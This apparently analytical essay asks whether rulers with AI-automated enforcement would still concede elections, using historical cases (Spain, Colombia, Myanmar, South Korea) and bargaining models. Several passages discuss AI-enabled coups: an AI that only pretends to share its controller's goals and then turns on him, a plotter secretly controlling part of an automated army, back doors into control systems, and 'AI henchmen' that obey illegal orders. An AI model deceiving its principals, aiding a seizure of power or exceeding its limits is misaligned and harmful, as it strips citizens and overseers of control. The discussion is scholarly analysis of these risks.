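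A constitution that outlasts a dictatorship seems to help the dictator avoid punishment. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) covers the last ruler before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Of the 54 rulers whose constitution survived them, 5 (about 9 percent) suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 14 of the other 59 (about 24 percent).

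With so few cases, a handful of judgments could change the result. For example, the article classifies Romania as having no inherited constitution, while the book classifies it as having one. The book still found that an inherited constitution made punishment 25 percent less likely after allowing for each ruler's age, time in office and other differences.

It is harder to show that the constitution itself protected former rulers. A ruler strong enough to impose one might have escaped punishment anyway, because he still had friends in the army. Albertus and Menaldo tried to address this problem by using the strength of the state and the legislature before the transition to predict which constitutions would survive. But a strong state might also protect former rulers in other ways, in which case this method wouldn't work.

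### What happens to dictators afterwards

Losing power to another dictator is usually more dangerous than losing it to a democracy. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The table gives the share of leaders who avoided exile, prison and death immediately after their regimes fell. In a personal dictatorship, one man controls policy and appointments, while in the table's other two regime types, a party or a group of officers can restrain the leader.

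| Type of regime | If a new dictatorship followed (percent) | If democracy followed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 36 | 80 |
| Military | 37 | 63 |
| Personal | 16 | 36 |

Figures on killings alone, by the political scientist Alexandre Debs, show the same pattern. According to Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?*, dictators who replaced other dictators killed 28 of 203 military rulers and 21 of 275 others. Democratic successors killed none of the 96 rulers they replaced. That zero depends partly on which successors count as democratic, since *Dealing with Dictators* lists Ceaușescu, who was executed in 1989, as Romania's last ruler before democracy.

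In the concession condition, these figures bear on L, the payoff after an overthrow, and S, the value of losing safely. A party leader who expects to lose power has good reason to prefer losing an election to being overthrown. But the comparison exaggerates how much democracy would protect a typical dictator, because rulers who already feel safe are more willing to allow it. The data also omit later punishment. A court sentenced South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996, eight years after he left office, although he was free again by the end of 1997.

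After losing power, personal dictators are no safer under democracy than party leaders are under a new dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is because a personal dictator leaves behind no professional army or well-organized party that could hold the new government to its promises.

A ruler who replaced his officers and party officials with machines would be in a similar position, or a worse one. Whoever took over the controls would command his machines. Automation would make him much less likely to lose power, but it could leave him with nobody to protect him if he did. That would lower S and make conceding less attractive.

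### Dangers that machines would not remove

A ruler needs insurance only if something still threatens him. The table lists the main threats, with a judgment on each that assumes machines do all the enforcing.

| Danger | With automated enforcement | Would free elections reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt from below | Mostly gone | Yes, but little would be left to reduce |
| Coup by armed subordinates | Gone once no officers command troops | Little would be left to reduce |
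| Rivals inside the ruling group | Remains if several people share control | Only if the rivals accept the results |
| Succession and death | Remains, and may get worse | Yes, by settling who comes next |
| Foreign enemies | Remains | Only if elections bring allies |
| Seizure of the control system | Grows | Probably not |

Automated enforcement would remove the dangers that elections are best at reducing, except for a disputed succession. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) finds that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he has concentrated great power in his own hands. A ruler who alone commanded every machine would be the extreme case. He could name an heir, but the heir would then have a reason to remove him early. Elections would solve the problem for the country, but they would help the ruler himself only if he cared what happened to his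 family or his work after he died, or if a fixed date for leaving office made his rivals willing to wait.

Stealing control of the machines could replace the traditional coup. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country if they could keep other forces from intervening. A hacker might therefore need to control only part of an automated army. The systems could also take power for themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a plotter carries out a successful coup using AI that only pretends to share his goals, and the AI then turns on him. Elections wouldn't stop a hacker or a disobedient machine, but an elected parliament might insist on outside inspections that a dictator's staff would be afraid to suggest.

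Rivals are probably most dangerous before automation is complete. Ministers and generals who expect machines to replace them have a reason to act against the ruler while they still command people. He might therefore need insurance for a few years, even if he would need very little once the machines were in place.

### Elections as protection from rivals

Strong enough rivals could still make the first section's incumbent concede. If they have a 35 percent chance of removing it and k is 2, holding on is worth about 46 (0.65 × 98 − 0.35 × 50), while conceding is worth 50.

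This assumes that holding elections removes the danger, but a rival who can take over the police machines can also do so under a constitution. If rivals have a chance r of seizing power after the concession, conceding is worth 50(1 − r) − 50r, or 50 − 100r, which is 15 when r is 0.35. Conceding is better than holding on only if elections cut the rivals' chance from 35 percent to less than 4 percent.

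Elections could deter rivals from seizing power if the rivals thought they might win one later, or if foreign allies would defend an elected government but not a dictator. Elections would be much less of a deterrent to rivals with no hope of winning votes. The head of a security agency who knows a back door into the control system may be such a rival.

The incumbent might also do better by making a deal with its rivals than by holding elections. Suppose sharing power and money with them reduced the value of ruling to 65 but cut the chance of removal to 5 percent. The deal would be worth about 59 to the incumbent, more than it would get from elections, and the public would get nothing.

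A dictator who fears losing power may look for protection from a reliable colleague before he considers democracy. According to Geddes and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the leadership changes in dictatorships since the Second World War led to democracy, while in more than half the regime continued under a new leader. Except in military regimes, leaders who lost office were also less likely to be punished if the regime survived, since their former allies then usually decided what happened to them.

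### Before and after control is settled

Nobody yet knows who would control fully automated enforcement. Suppose three contenders have equal chances of winning control. Each has an expected value of 0 if the winner's power is unchecked and about 37 if it is limited, so all three should want limits. Once one of them has won and has a 98 percent chance of keeping control, unchecked rule is worth 97 to the winner and limited rule is worth 69. The winner then prefers unchecked rule, and the losers can no longer insist on the limits they still want.

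Forethought makes this case with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules before learning what position they will hold. It argues that even the most powerful leaders would have good reason, behind the veil, to support strong safeguards against AI-enabled coups.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, quickly leads to far more capable systems. The first project to build AGI could then become a world government in practice, and it would decide alone whether to give any power back. The paper therefore favors a project run by several democratic governments that fix their voting shares in advance, though it presents these conclusions as tentative.

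It also describes a check that could last after one country took the lead. Other countries might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed for chipmaking, unless they got access to the systems. As long as these threats were credible, the leading country could not be sure of keeping its power and would still have a reason to insure against losing it. But foreign governments would probably ask for a share of control for themselves, and might not care whether the leading country's citizens could vote.

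No one has yet contested control of automated enforcement, so the evidence about timing has to come from ordinary constitutions. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg compared three Asian countries and found that constitution writers created stronger courts where no party could be sure of winning, as in South Korea in 1987, than where one party dominated, as in Taiwan. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues more generally that a new constitution strengthens legal limits on the state most when several political forces agree on it while power is dispersed.

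These findings fit the insurance argument, but Ginsburg studied only three countries, and dispersed power isn't the same as uncertainty about the future. Three parties may have to compromise because each can block the others, even if they all know who will win the next election. The politicians who wrote these constitutions also expected to compete again every few years. A contest for control of every soldier and police officer might happen only once, which makes insurance more valuable beforehand but gives the winner less reason to honour it.

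The 2026 note recommends that the governments running an AGI project adopt temporary rules and renegotiate them after a set number of years, as the members of Intelsat, an international satellite organization, once did. By then, governments would know more about the technology, but they would also know who was ahead, and the leader would have less reason to agree to limits. If uncertainty about who will lead makes contenders willing to accept limits as insurance, the most important limits have to be in the temporary rules.

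Autocrats could insure against one another without involving the public. A ruler and his generals might agree that no machine would fire without codes from two of them, which would protect each from the others but give citizens no vote. In a democracy, the same uncertainty about keeping power could lead politicians to strengthen existing courts and elections. This uncertainty is therefore a better reason to expect democracies to protect themselves than to expect dictators to create new democracies.

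Contenders will also accept limits only if they doubt their own chances of winning control. If two rivals each believe they have a 75 percent chance, both will refuse limits, and at least one of them will be overestimating its chances. Treisman's evidence on overconfident rulers suggests that this could easily happen.

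## Bargains among rival elites

A group might win control of automated enforcement, and its members would still quarrel. Quarrels among powerful people have sometimes led them to give others the vote. A faction of the regime may look for allies in the opposition, or a newly rich group may want protection from the state. Existing voters may also extend the vote because they expect it to improve government.

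### Hardliners, reformers and moderates

In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition to democracy begins, directly or indirectly, with a serious split inside the regime. Hardliners want to keep authoritarian rule, while reformers think the regime will eventually need some kind of electoral approval. The claim is hard to refute because every regime contains some disagreement. A protest can also cause the split, as it did among party officials in Leipzig.

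In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski divided the opposition as well, into moderates who will accept guarantees for the old rulers and radicals who won't. He ranked the results of each choice of allies, with 4 as the best.

| Reformers side with | Moderates side with | Result | Reformers' ranking | Moderates' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Radicals | The dictatorship survives unchanged | 2 | 1 |
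| Hardliners | Reformers | The dictatorship survives but makes concessions | 4 | 2 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | 1 | 4 |
| Moderates | Reformers | Democracy with guarantees | 3 | 3 |

With these rankings, reformers do better by siding with the hardliners whatever the moderates do, so the dictatorship relaxes a little and survives. Reformers have a reason to break with the hardliners only if they expect to do well enough in elections to rank democracy with guarantees first. Even then, the moderates would be tempted to join the radicals and drop the guarantees once the reformers had broken with the hardliners. The reformers therefore need some way to hold the moderates to the deal.

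### Spain from 1976 to 1978

After Franco's death, Spaniards disagreed about what to do with the dictatorship's laws, according to *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* (Sánchez Navarro, 1990). Hardliners, known as the "bunker", wanted to keep them. The opposition wanted an immediate break, with an amnesty and a new government to organize free elections. Reformers wanted much the same result as the opposition but meant to reach it through the existing laws.

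Neither the regime nor the opposition could get its way alone. Linz and Stepan, in *The Paradigmatic Case of Reforma Pactada-Ruptura Pactada*, describe rulers who thought that staying in power would take more repression than was acceptable in Western Europe, and opponents who couldn't overthrow a regime that the army supported. In a poll ten years after Franco's death, only 13 percent of Spaniards thought the regime could have continued unchanged, and only 18 percent thought the opposition had been strong enough to overthrow it. (Hindsight may have influenced both answers.)

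The need to keep the army loyal also determined how the reformers changed the regime. The king had sworn to uphold Franco's constitution, and according to Linz and Stepan, the reformers could be sure of the army's obedience only if they changed that constitution by its own rules. Franco's parliament, the Cortes, therefore had to vote for its own abolition.

The dictatorship's parliament had about 530 members, and most owed their seats to an appointment or to an office in local government, the official union or the single party. As Sánchez Navarro explains, members who lost such an office also lost their seats, and the government had great power over these offices. The dictatorship had built a parliament that did what the government wanted, which was now to bring in democracy.

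The reformers also asked for a little at a time. In May 1976 the Cortes passed a law on public meetings with only 4 votes against, perhaps because the government could still ban any demonstration. In June it debated a bill to allow political associations, which Adolfo Suárez, then a minister, and his allies presented as consistent with the constitution. An old fascist leader, Raimundo Fernández-Cuesta, correctly predicted that the bill would bring in political parties, and objected that it amounted to revolution.

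The king made Suárez prime minister in July. Share prices fell and the opposition despaired, because he had spent his whole career in the single party. That background probably helped him with the hardliners. His Law for Political Reform provided for a freely elected parliament. As a concession to conservatives, he guaranteed each province a minimum number of seats, which favoured rural voters. The Cortes passed the law on 18 November by 425 votes to 59, and voters approved it in a referendum a month later.

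Suárez then had to persuade the opposition to take part. According to the reference series Country Studies, his government negotiated the electoral law with the opposition parties. But the left also demanded the legalization of the Communist Party, which many officers hated. Suárez legalized the party in April 1977, and its leader, Santiago Carrillo, accepted the monarchy. *La legalización del Partido Comunista durante la Transición* examines secret cables from the American ambassador, which indicate that economic motives mattered in the decision. The Communists led the largest union movement, and prices were rising by about 25 percent a year.

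Suárez's new party won the election of June 1977 with 34 percent of the vote, and he stayed in office. That October he got all the parties in parliament to agree to the Moncloa Pact, which held down wages in return for tax and social reforms. He told Stepan in 1990 that he had considered imposing an economic plan by decree but decided that one the parties had agreed to would work better. The lower house approved the pact with one vote against. In December 1978 voters approved a democratic constitution.

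Some on the left thought their leaders had settled for too little. Linz and Stepan cite a study of 324 workers' representatives in Madrid and Barcelona, in which 57 percent thought a clean break had been impossible at the time and 39 percent thought it could have worked.

The reformers needed the opposition leaders to keep the streets calm and restrain wage demands, and the opposition leaders needed the reformers to win over the army and the Cortes. If machines did the policing and most of the work, the opposition's help would be worth little. Reformers would still disagree with hardliners, but they would have less reason to bring in the opposition to settle the disagreement, though Western Europe would still penalize repression.

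### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's Liberal and Conservative leaders made a pact that ended a dictatorship but left voters with little choice. From 1948, fighting between supporters of the two parties killed perhaps 200,000 people across the countryside. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla took power in 1953 and began to build a movement of his own. The party leaders, who had helped start the violence, now had a common enemy. They negotiated in Spain, where the Conservative leader Laureano Gómez was in exile. In May 1957, strikes and a shutdown by business owners led the army to remove Rojas, and the officers who replaced him handed power to the parties in August 1958.

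Under the agreement, known as the National Front, the parties alternated in the presidency for four terms and divided the seats in Congress and most government posts equally, regardless of how people voted. Other politicians could hold a seat only by running under one of the two party names. About 95 percent of voters approved the arrangement in a plebiscite in December 1957, the first national vote in which Colombian women took part. Turnout in congressional elections then fell from about 69 percent in 1958 to 37 percent in 1964.

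The first section's values show why two evenly matched parties might prefer such a deal. Each would get an expected 45 from a free election (an even chance of 70 or 20). Dividing unchecked rule equally would give each 50. Fighting over it might destroy 40 of the 100 and leave each with an expected 30. Both parties do better by sharing power than by competing for it, as long as they can keep everyone else out.

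The Front reduced the killing between the parties. But in 1970, when the rules reserved the presidency for a Conservative, Rojas ran as one and officially lost by less than two percentage points. His supporters alleged fraud, and some of them later formed a guerrilla group named after the election date. O'Donnell and Schmitter acknowledged that pacts move a country towards democracy by undemocratic means. Electoral competition in Colombia opened up after 1974, but a pact between stronger parties might have lasted longer.

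Colombia's party leaders needed public support partly because their followers did the killing. Villagers with rifles and machetes had to accept the peace, and a plebiscite helped show them that both parties had accepted it. If machines had done the fighting, the two leaders who negotiated in Spain could have ended it by switching the machines off.

### Newly rich groups that want protection

Other bargains begin outside the regime, with people who have money but no political rights. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that democracy usually comes about because these people fear the state will take their property. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite instead fears that poor voters would take its wealth.

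The two accounts make different predictions about inequality. If fear of poor voters is what prevents democracy, very unequal countries should rarely become democratic. Ansell and Samuels reply that incomes usually become less equal when industry grows, because the incomes of merchants and manufacturers rise faster than those of the poor. China's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, was 0.24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was equally poor. Britain's was 0.51 in 1867, the year it gave many urban workers the vote. In their account, unequal landholding makes democracy less likely, because it means there is a strong landed elite with property it can't hide or move.

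Their model has a landed elite that governs, a bourgeoisie that owns most of industry, and the masses. The elite takes a share t of the bourgeoisie's income Y. If the bourgeoisie rebels and wins, it sets a lower tax s and spends the money on public goods, which are worth V to it. With a probability p of winning and a cost of fighting c, it rebels when

p[(t − s)Y + V] > c.

If the bourgeoisie would otherwise rebel, the elite may prefer to share power peacefully. The bourgeoisie has a better chance if it fights alongside the masses, but then the masses set the tax. In this example, with invented numbers, the elite takes 40 percent.

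| | Bourgeoisie before industry grows | Bourgeoisie after industry grows | The same bourgeoisie with the masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Tax after a victory (percent) | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Value of public goods | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from a victory | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Chance of victory | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cost of fighting | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Expected gain from rebelling | −5 | 5 | 8 |

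Growth makes rebellion worthwhile for the bourgeoisie by giving it more to protect and a better chance of winning. The bourgeoisie then accepts the higher tax that comes with broad suffrage because it needs mass support for the rebellion.

Ansell and Samuels tested the predictions on data from 1850 to 1993. They measured rural inequality by multiplying the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people living outside cities. Moving from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of income inequality made an autocracy four to six times as likely to become democratic in a given year. The same move in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. Quadrupling a 1 percent annual chance of becoming democratic, for example, would raise the chance over twenty years from 18 to 56 percent.

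They also looked for Acemoglu and Robinson's pattern, in which democracy is most likely at moderate inequality, and found little sign of it. The best-fitting hump-shaped curve peaked at a Gini of about 0.53, which is higher than the Gini of three quarters of autocracies.

The results are weaker in the hardest tests. When Ansell and Samuels allowed for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, they could no longer distinguish the effect of either income or rural inequality from chance, though that test also dropped a third of the cases. After 1955, income inequality had a weaker effect on their simplest measure of democracy, and rural inequality had no clear effect. *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* (Ansell and Samuels 2015) nevertheless reports the same overall pattern in data that begin in 1820.

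A Gini coefficient also can't show whether the rich are, say, relatives of the ruler or manufacturers who fear him. Incomes in China became much less equal after 1980, but the Communist Party invited private business owners to become members instead of giving them a free vote. Membership didn't make them safe. In November 2020 regulators halted a huge share sale by Jack Ma's company Ant less than two weeks after he had publicly criticized them, and though he had good reason to want protection from the state, he had no means of demanding it.

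These bargains tend to stop short of full democracy. In Ansell and Samuels' data, high income inequality made full autocracies more likely to become partial democracies but had little effect on their chances of becoming full democracies. Ansell says in *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, a University of Oxford interview, that regime change happens almost entirely among relatively wealthy people. He includes many workers in that group because the working class in most countries earned well above the median.

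AI could create a new group of this kind. The owners of AI companies might become enormously rich under rulers who could seize their data centres, so inequality might again give some people a reason to want courts and a parliament. But a ruler with his own automated army could cut the bourgeoisie's chance of victory in the example from 0.5 to 0.02, and it would submit. If the companies ran some of the machines, they would keep their bargaining power but would no longer need the masses. In the example, if the masses' help no longer improved the bourgeoisie's chances, its expected gain from fighting for a broad vote would fall from 8 to 2. Fighting alone would still be worth 5, so it would demand rights for itself instead of a broad vote.

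The owners might also leave. Ansell points out that rich people who can move their money abroad have less to fear from a dictator and so less reason to want democracy, though their ability to leave also makes dictatorship less profitable. Owners can easily move software and money, but not a data centre.

### Voters who enlarge the electorate

People who already have the vote may choose to share it even if nobody threatens them. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain this by how politicians win elections. A party can win a small electorate by giving jobs and favours to just over half the voters, but when there are many voters it can't afford enough favours and has to offer something that benefits everyone.

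In a version of their example, a country has 100 people with one unit of money each, and 50 of them can vote. The government can tax away all the money and either hand it out or spend it on a sewer system worth 3 units to each person. One party promises the sewers. Its rival promises slightly more than 3 units in cash to each of about 33 voters, which is as many as it can afford to pay, and wins by 33 votes to 17. Everyone else is taxed and gets nothing.

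If all 100 people could vote, 33 bought votes would lose. Both parties would promise sewers, and everyone would get 3. The 17 voters who got nothing before would be much better off, and the other 33 would be no worse off. Before voters know which group they will be in, the old system is worth an average of 2 to them, so they all have a reason to widen the franchise. They needn't enfranchise everyone, however, because in this example an electorate of 67 is enough to make buying 33 votes a losing strategy.

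In the fuller model, members of the elite disagree about extending the vote. Parties spend most on favours for swing voters, who therefore prefer the old system. Reform passes when the voters who miss out on these favours are a majority and public goods are valuable enough. If no public goods are worth providing, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only mean more people to share the money with.

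Nineteenth-century Britain needed many public works. In the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Rich voters couldn't avoid epidemics that began in poor districts. As Britain extended the vote, local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, which counts against the view that the vote was mainly a way to give the poor money.

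The spending is consistent with Lizzeri and Persico's explanation but doesn't prove it, since growing cities would have needed sewers under any electorate. A later extension of the local vote, however, seems to have reduced spending on public goods, when a reform in 1894 gave poorer ratepayers more say in town councils. Lizzeri and Persico claim only that their model can explain British reform without appealing to fear, not that fear played no part.

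*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* places their work among theories in which elites widen the vote because they can't pay for a valuable project alone. Parties may also have a simpler motive. Aidt and Franck mention the view that elite factions enlarge the electorate because they expect the new voters to support them. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, a minority in parliament, passed the Reform Act of 1867 partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals, but lost the election of 1868.

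Neither motive depends on anything the excluded people can do, so neither would disappear just because machines had made those people powerless. But both require competitive elections among the elite, because a ruler who faces no election has no voters to buy or add. Both also require that the elite's votes still decide who controls the machines.

Great wealth could remove the reason to share the vote. Suppose automation made the example country ten times as rich and the sewers still cost 100. The 50 voters could divide 1,000 among themselves, averaging 20 each. If everyone voted, they would average at most 12, with 3 from the sewers and 9 from an equal share of the remaining 900. They would lose by widening the vote once the country was more than about twice as rich as before. This assumes people would want no more public goods than when they were poor, which is probably too pessimistic.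 But rich people with machines to filter their air and water might need public goods less than Victorian merchants did.

### One controller or several

A ruler who alone controlled every machine would have no one to bargain with. He might have reformist advisers, but they couldn't offer the opposition anything without his permission. Rich people could ask him for courts, and voters could ask him for an election, but he could refuse both.

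Control may well be divided, at least for a time, among security agencies, companies, engineers and foreign suppliers, who can each withhold something the others need. They would then keep bargaining. The table lists guesses about what might lead each to involve the public, and what each might accept instead.

| Who holds part of the control | Why it might want public elections | What it might accept instead |
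|---|---|---|
| A security agency | To stop a rival agency from choosing the next ruler | A veto over the use of force |
| An AI company | To have a parliament that can stop the state from seizing it | A seat on a ruling council |
| Engineers | Because they sympathize with the opposition | Money and safety |
| A foreign supplier | Because voters at home object to arming a dictator | A contract and a promise of reform |

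Rival elites can arrange everything in the last column more easily than a free election, and without having to trust millions of strangers. Such bargains therefore tend to stop at oligarchy, in which a few power holders restrain one another and nobody else has a say.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, describes how an oligarchy might keep elections. In her scenario Americans still vote, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help to choose the candidates, who compete over how much the state will pay people without jobs. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. She also suggests that AI systems might one day enforce agreements permanently, so that rival powers could divide the world's resources among themselves. She is unsure whether such enforcement is technically possible.

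If it were, it would help oligarchs more than voters. Distrust is one of the few reasons power holders have to prefer elections to a private deal. In the Colombian example, a power-sharing deal is worth 50 to each side if it holds and 30 if it ends in a fight, while a free election is worth 45. Both sides would prefer the election only if they expected the loser to accept the result and thought the deal had more than a 25 percent chance of ending in a fight. Machines that reliably enforced the deal would remove that reason to hold an election.

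### What would bring the public in

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide power may let a vote decide. But they could also toss a coin, take turns or ask an outsider to judge, so voting needs some advantage over these. Przeworski suggested one in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). When people are about equally able to fight, the side with more votes would probably win a civil war, so the losers learn from the count that they had better accept the result. He added that this stops working once professionals with advanced weapons do the fighting, because numbers no longer predict who would win. Automation would weaken the link much further, since a faction with 30 percent of the vote and most of the drones could lose an election and still expect to win a war.

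Votes could still settle disputes if the machines obeyed the result. Spain's officers obeyed a government that many of them disliked, partly because it had kept to the law, and their obedience made votes in the Cortes and the referendum worth winning. If developers built military systems to follow lawful orders, and no faction could secretly alter them, winning a lawful election would bring control of force. Rivals who distrusted one another might agree to such systems for their own protection. For democracy, they would also have to write a law that gave the vote to the public instead of keeping it to themselves, and a ballot among 200 insiders would settle their disputes just as well.

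A faction might also give the public the vote because mass support made it stronger. In the bourgeoisie's case, a broad vote was worthwhile only if the masses raised the chance of victory from 50 percent to more than 65. Mass support might still help that much under automated enforcement if people ran some essential services, or if foreign governments would supply chips only to the side that had won an election. Weaker factions would have the most reason to offer the vote, since the strongest could expect to win without help. But a faction would have to make the offer while the outcome was still in doubt, and hold the election while it still needed its supporters.

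An oligarchy may later extend the vote. Britain before 1832 was an oligarchy with competitive elections, and its members eventually found reasons to let others vote. If the power holders in an automated state settled their disputes by voting among themselves, some of them might find that they would do better with a larger electorate, like the 17 voters who got neither sewers nor favours. If they divided power by fixed shares instead, none of them would have this reason to extend the vote.

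## Whether a concession would last

A faction that promised people the vote while it needed their support could cancel the next election once it no longer did. Rulers have often found this hard because taking back a concession requires many people's help, and some refuse.

### What stopped the troops in Seoul

South Korea's rulers conceded free presidential elections in 1987. On the night of 3 December 2024, an elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent special forces to the National Assembly. Staff piled furniture against the doors while crowds outside blocked army vehicles. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's defence command, later testified that his superior had ordered him to bring the lawmakers out, and that he, Cho, had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had got inside voted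 unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The crowd made it harder for them to obey, and the vote gave officers a legal reason to refuse.

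Officials have sometimes defeated a coup when the army wouldn't. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge of Germany's new republic, and most army commanders declined to fight them. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days.

A divided army protects a democracy only if its loyal units know that others are loyal too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the generals support them. A tenth of the army can win if the rest believe the announcement. Davidson thinks a plotter who secretly controlled 10 percent of an automated army could likewise succeed if the other 90 percent did nothing in a confusing crisis, so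 machines that stayed neutral would not protect a democracy.

Human officials also worry about what may happen to them later. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine an American prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight, and a warden who forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the law doesn't treat the system as a person and the state may be immune.

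Full automation under one controller would remove all of these protections. It might also end rulers' dependence on the rest of society, which has constrained them even after successful coups. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who returned power to civilians because so many people were dissatisfied, and points out that AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a junta needs.

### Myanmar from 2011 to 2021

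Myanmar's generals designed a concession they could take back. In May 2008, soon after a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people, they held a referendum on a constitution they had written and announced that 92 percent of voters approved.

| What the army kept | How the constitution secured it |
|---|---|
| Control of force | The commander-in-chief ran the army without civilian oversight and chose the ministers for defence, police and borders |
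| A veto over amendments | Serving officers held 166 of the 664 seats in parliament, and amendments needed more than 75 percent |
| A way back | In an emergency, the president could hand all power to the commander-in-chief |
| Safety | Members of the old government had immunity for their official acts |

Elected members held exactly 75 percent of the seats, so even if they all agreed, they needed at least one officer's vote to change the constitution.

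Thein Sein, a former general, became president of Myanmar in March 2011 after an election that the main opposition party had boycotted. His government freed hundreds of political prisoners, legalized trade unions and stopped censoring newspapers before publication. Mobile phones became cheap enough for most people. In November 2015 the opposition, led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won about four fifths of the elected seats, and the army let it form a government. The generals had gained relief from Western sanctions and become less dependent on China, and they kept control of the armed forces under the civilian government.

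In March 2020 the officers in parliament blocked amendments that would have gradually reduced their share of the seats. That November Suu Kyi's party won again, and the army's party won only 33 of the 476 elected seats that were filled. The army alleged fraud, which the election commission rejected. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and President Win Myint. A vice-president whom the army had nominated became acting president and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, who would otherwise have had to retire that summer.

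The generals took power back easily but struggled to keep control of the country. Hundreds of thousands of doctors, teachers, railway workers, bank clerks and officials stopped work, and after soldiers shot protesters, many people took up arms. A decade of phones and open politics had made people harder to govern by force. The generals had kept the weapons, but they still needed soldiers to fire them and workers to run the trains. Fully automated enforcement would have made the soldiers unnecessary, and an automated economy would have made most of the strikers unnecessary too.

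### Cheaper to grant, harder to believe

A ruler gives up less by granting a concession it can revoke. In the first section's example, an incumbent with machine enforcers and a 60 percent chance of winning gets about 95 from holding on and 50 from a concession it can't take back. Someone would have to offer it another 45 to make it concede. Suppose instead that it could seize power again after losing an election, and that lost trade and general disruption would then reduce its payoff by 30, to 65. Conceding would be worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 65 = 68, and a foreign sponsor could persuade it to hold elections by paying it 27 in advance.

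For that price, the sponsor would get elections, but the incumbent would respect the results only if it won. Paying in instalments and stopping if there was a coup would work better, but a defeated incumbent would leave only if the remaining payments were worth more than 45, since losing safely is worth only 20. Automation might therefore lead to more elections and fewer changes of government.

Citizens would have good reason to distrust such elections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote prevents a revolution only because it is harder to take back than a promise of money. With the numbers used earlier, citizens would do better to revolt if they thought democracy had less than about a 56 percent chance of lasting.

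A ruler with complete control has no reason to care whether people believe his promises. But while he still needs workers, allies or engineers, he may want them to believe him, which is difficult when his machines would let him break any promise safely. He might then want machines that could stop him from breaking his promises.

### Enforcers that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and would not break the law to carry out a legal one. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman".

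A law-following agent would have to find the relevant law, apply it to its planned action, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore facts such as whether it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to pardon it. Before using an agent in a sensitive post, the government would have to test it and reject it if it scored too low. Courts could also cancel regulations issued by a henchman, and computer chips might refuse to run an agent without a certificate.

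Understanding the law may not be the main obstacle for AI systems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an early ChatGPT model earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while a later OpenAI model earned several A-plus grades in spring 2025. But an exam is a poor test of whether an agent would disobey a general. Current systems also still sometimes exceed the limits their developers set.

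A coup would also raise questions that lawyers dispute. Myanmar's generals claimed to be following the constitution because the vice-president, as acting president, had signed the emergency order. President Win Myint later testified that officers had asked him to resign on the morning of the coup and that he had refused. A law-following army would have had to decide whether the vice-president could act for a president whom soldiers had just arrested. It should have decided that he couldn't, but an agent that checked only for the right signature might have obeyed the order.

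A ruler could also change the law or the judges. If the agents followed whatever the highest court decided, whoever controlled the court would control them. Davidson suggests the agents should predict what reasonable judges acting in good faith would decide, which would help only if nobody could retrain them to apply a different idea of good faith. Even honest judges could be dangerous, because a single judge might change the behaviour of every machine in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues propose sending such disputes first to panels of judges chosen at random from different districts. They leave open whether agents could refuse to accept a president's own interpretation of the law.

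Forethought notes that the main US policy on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the government could withdraw at any time. It recommends that Congress put limits into the military and intelligence bills it has to pass each year. A statute is harder to remove than a directive, but it doesn't constrain a president whose machines follow orders that violate it.

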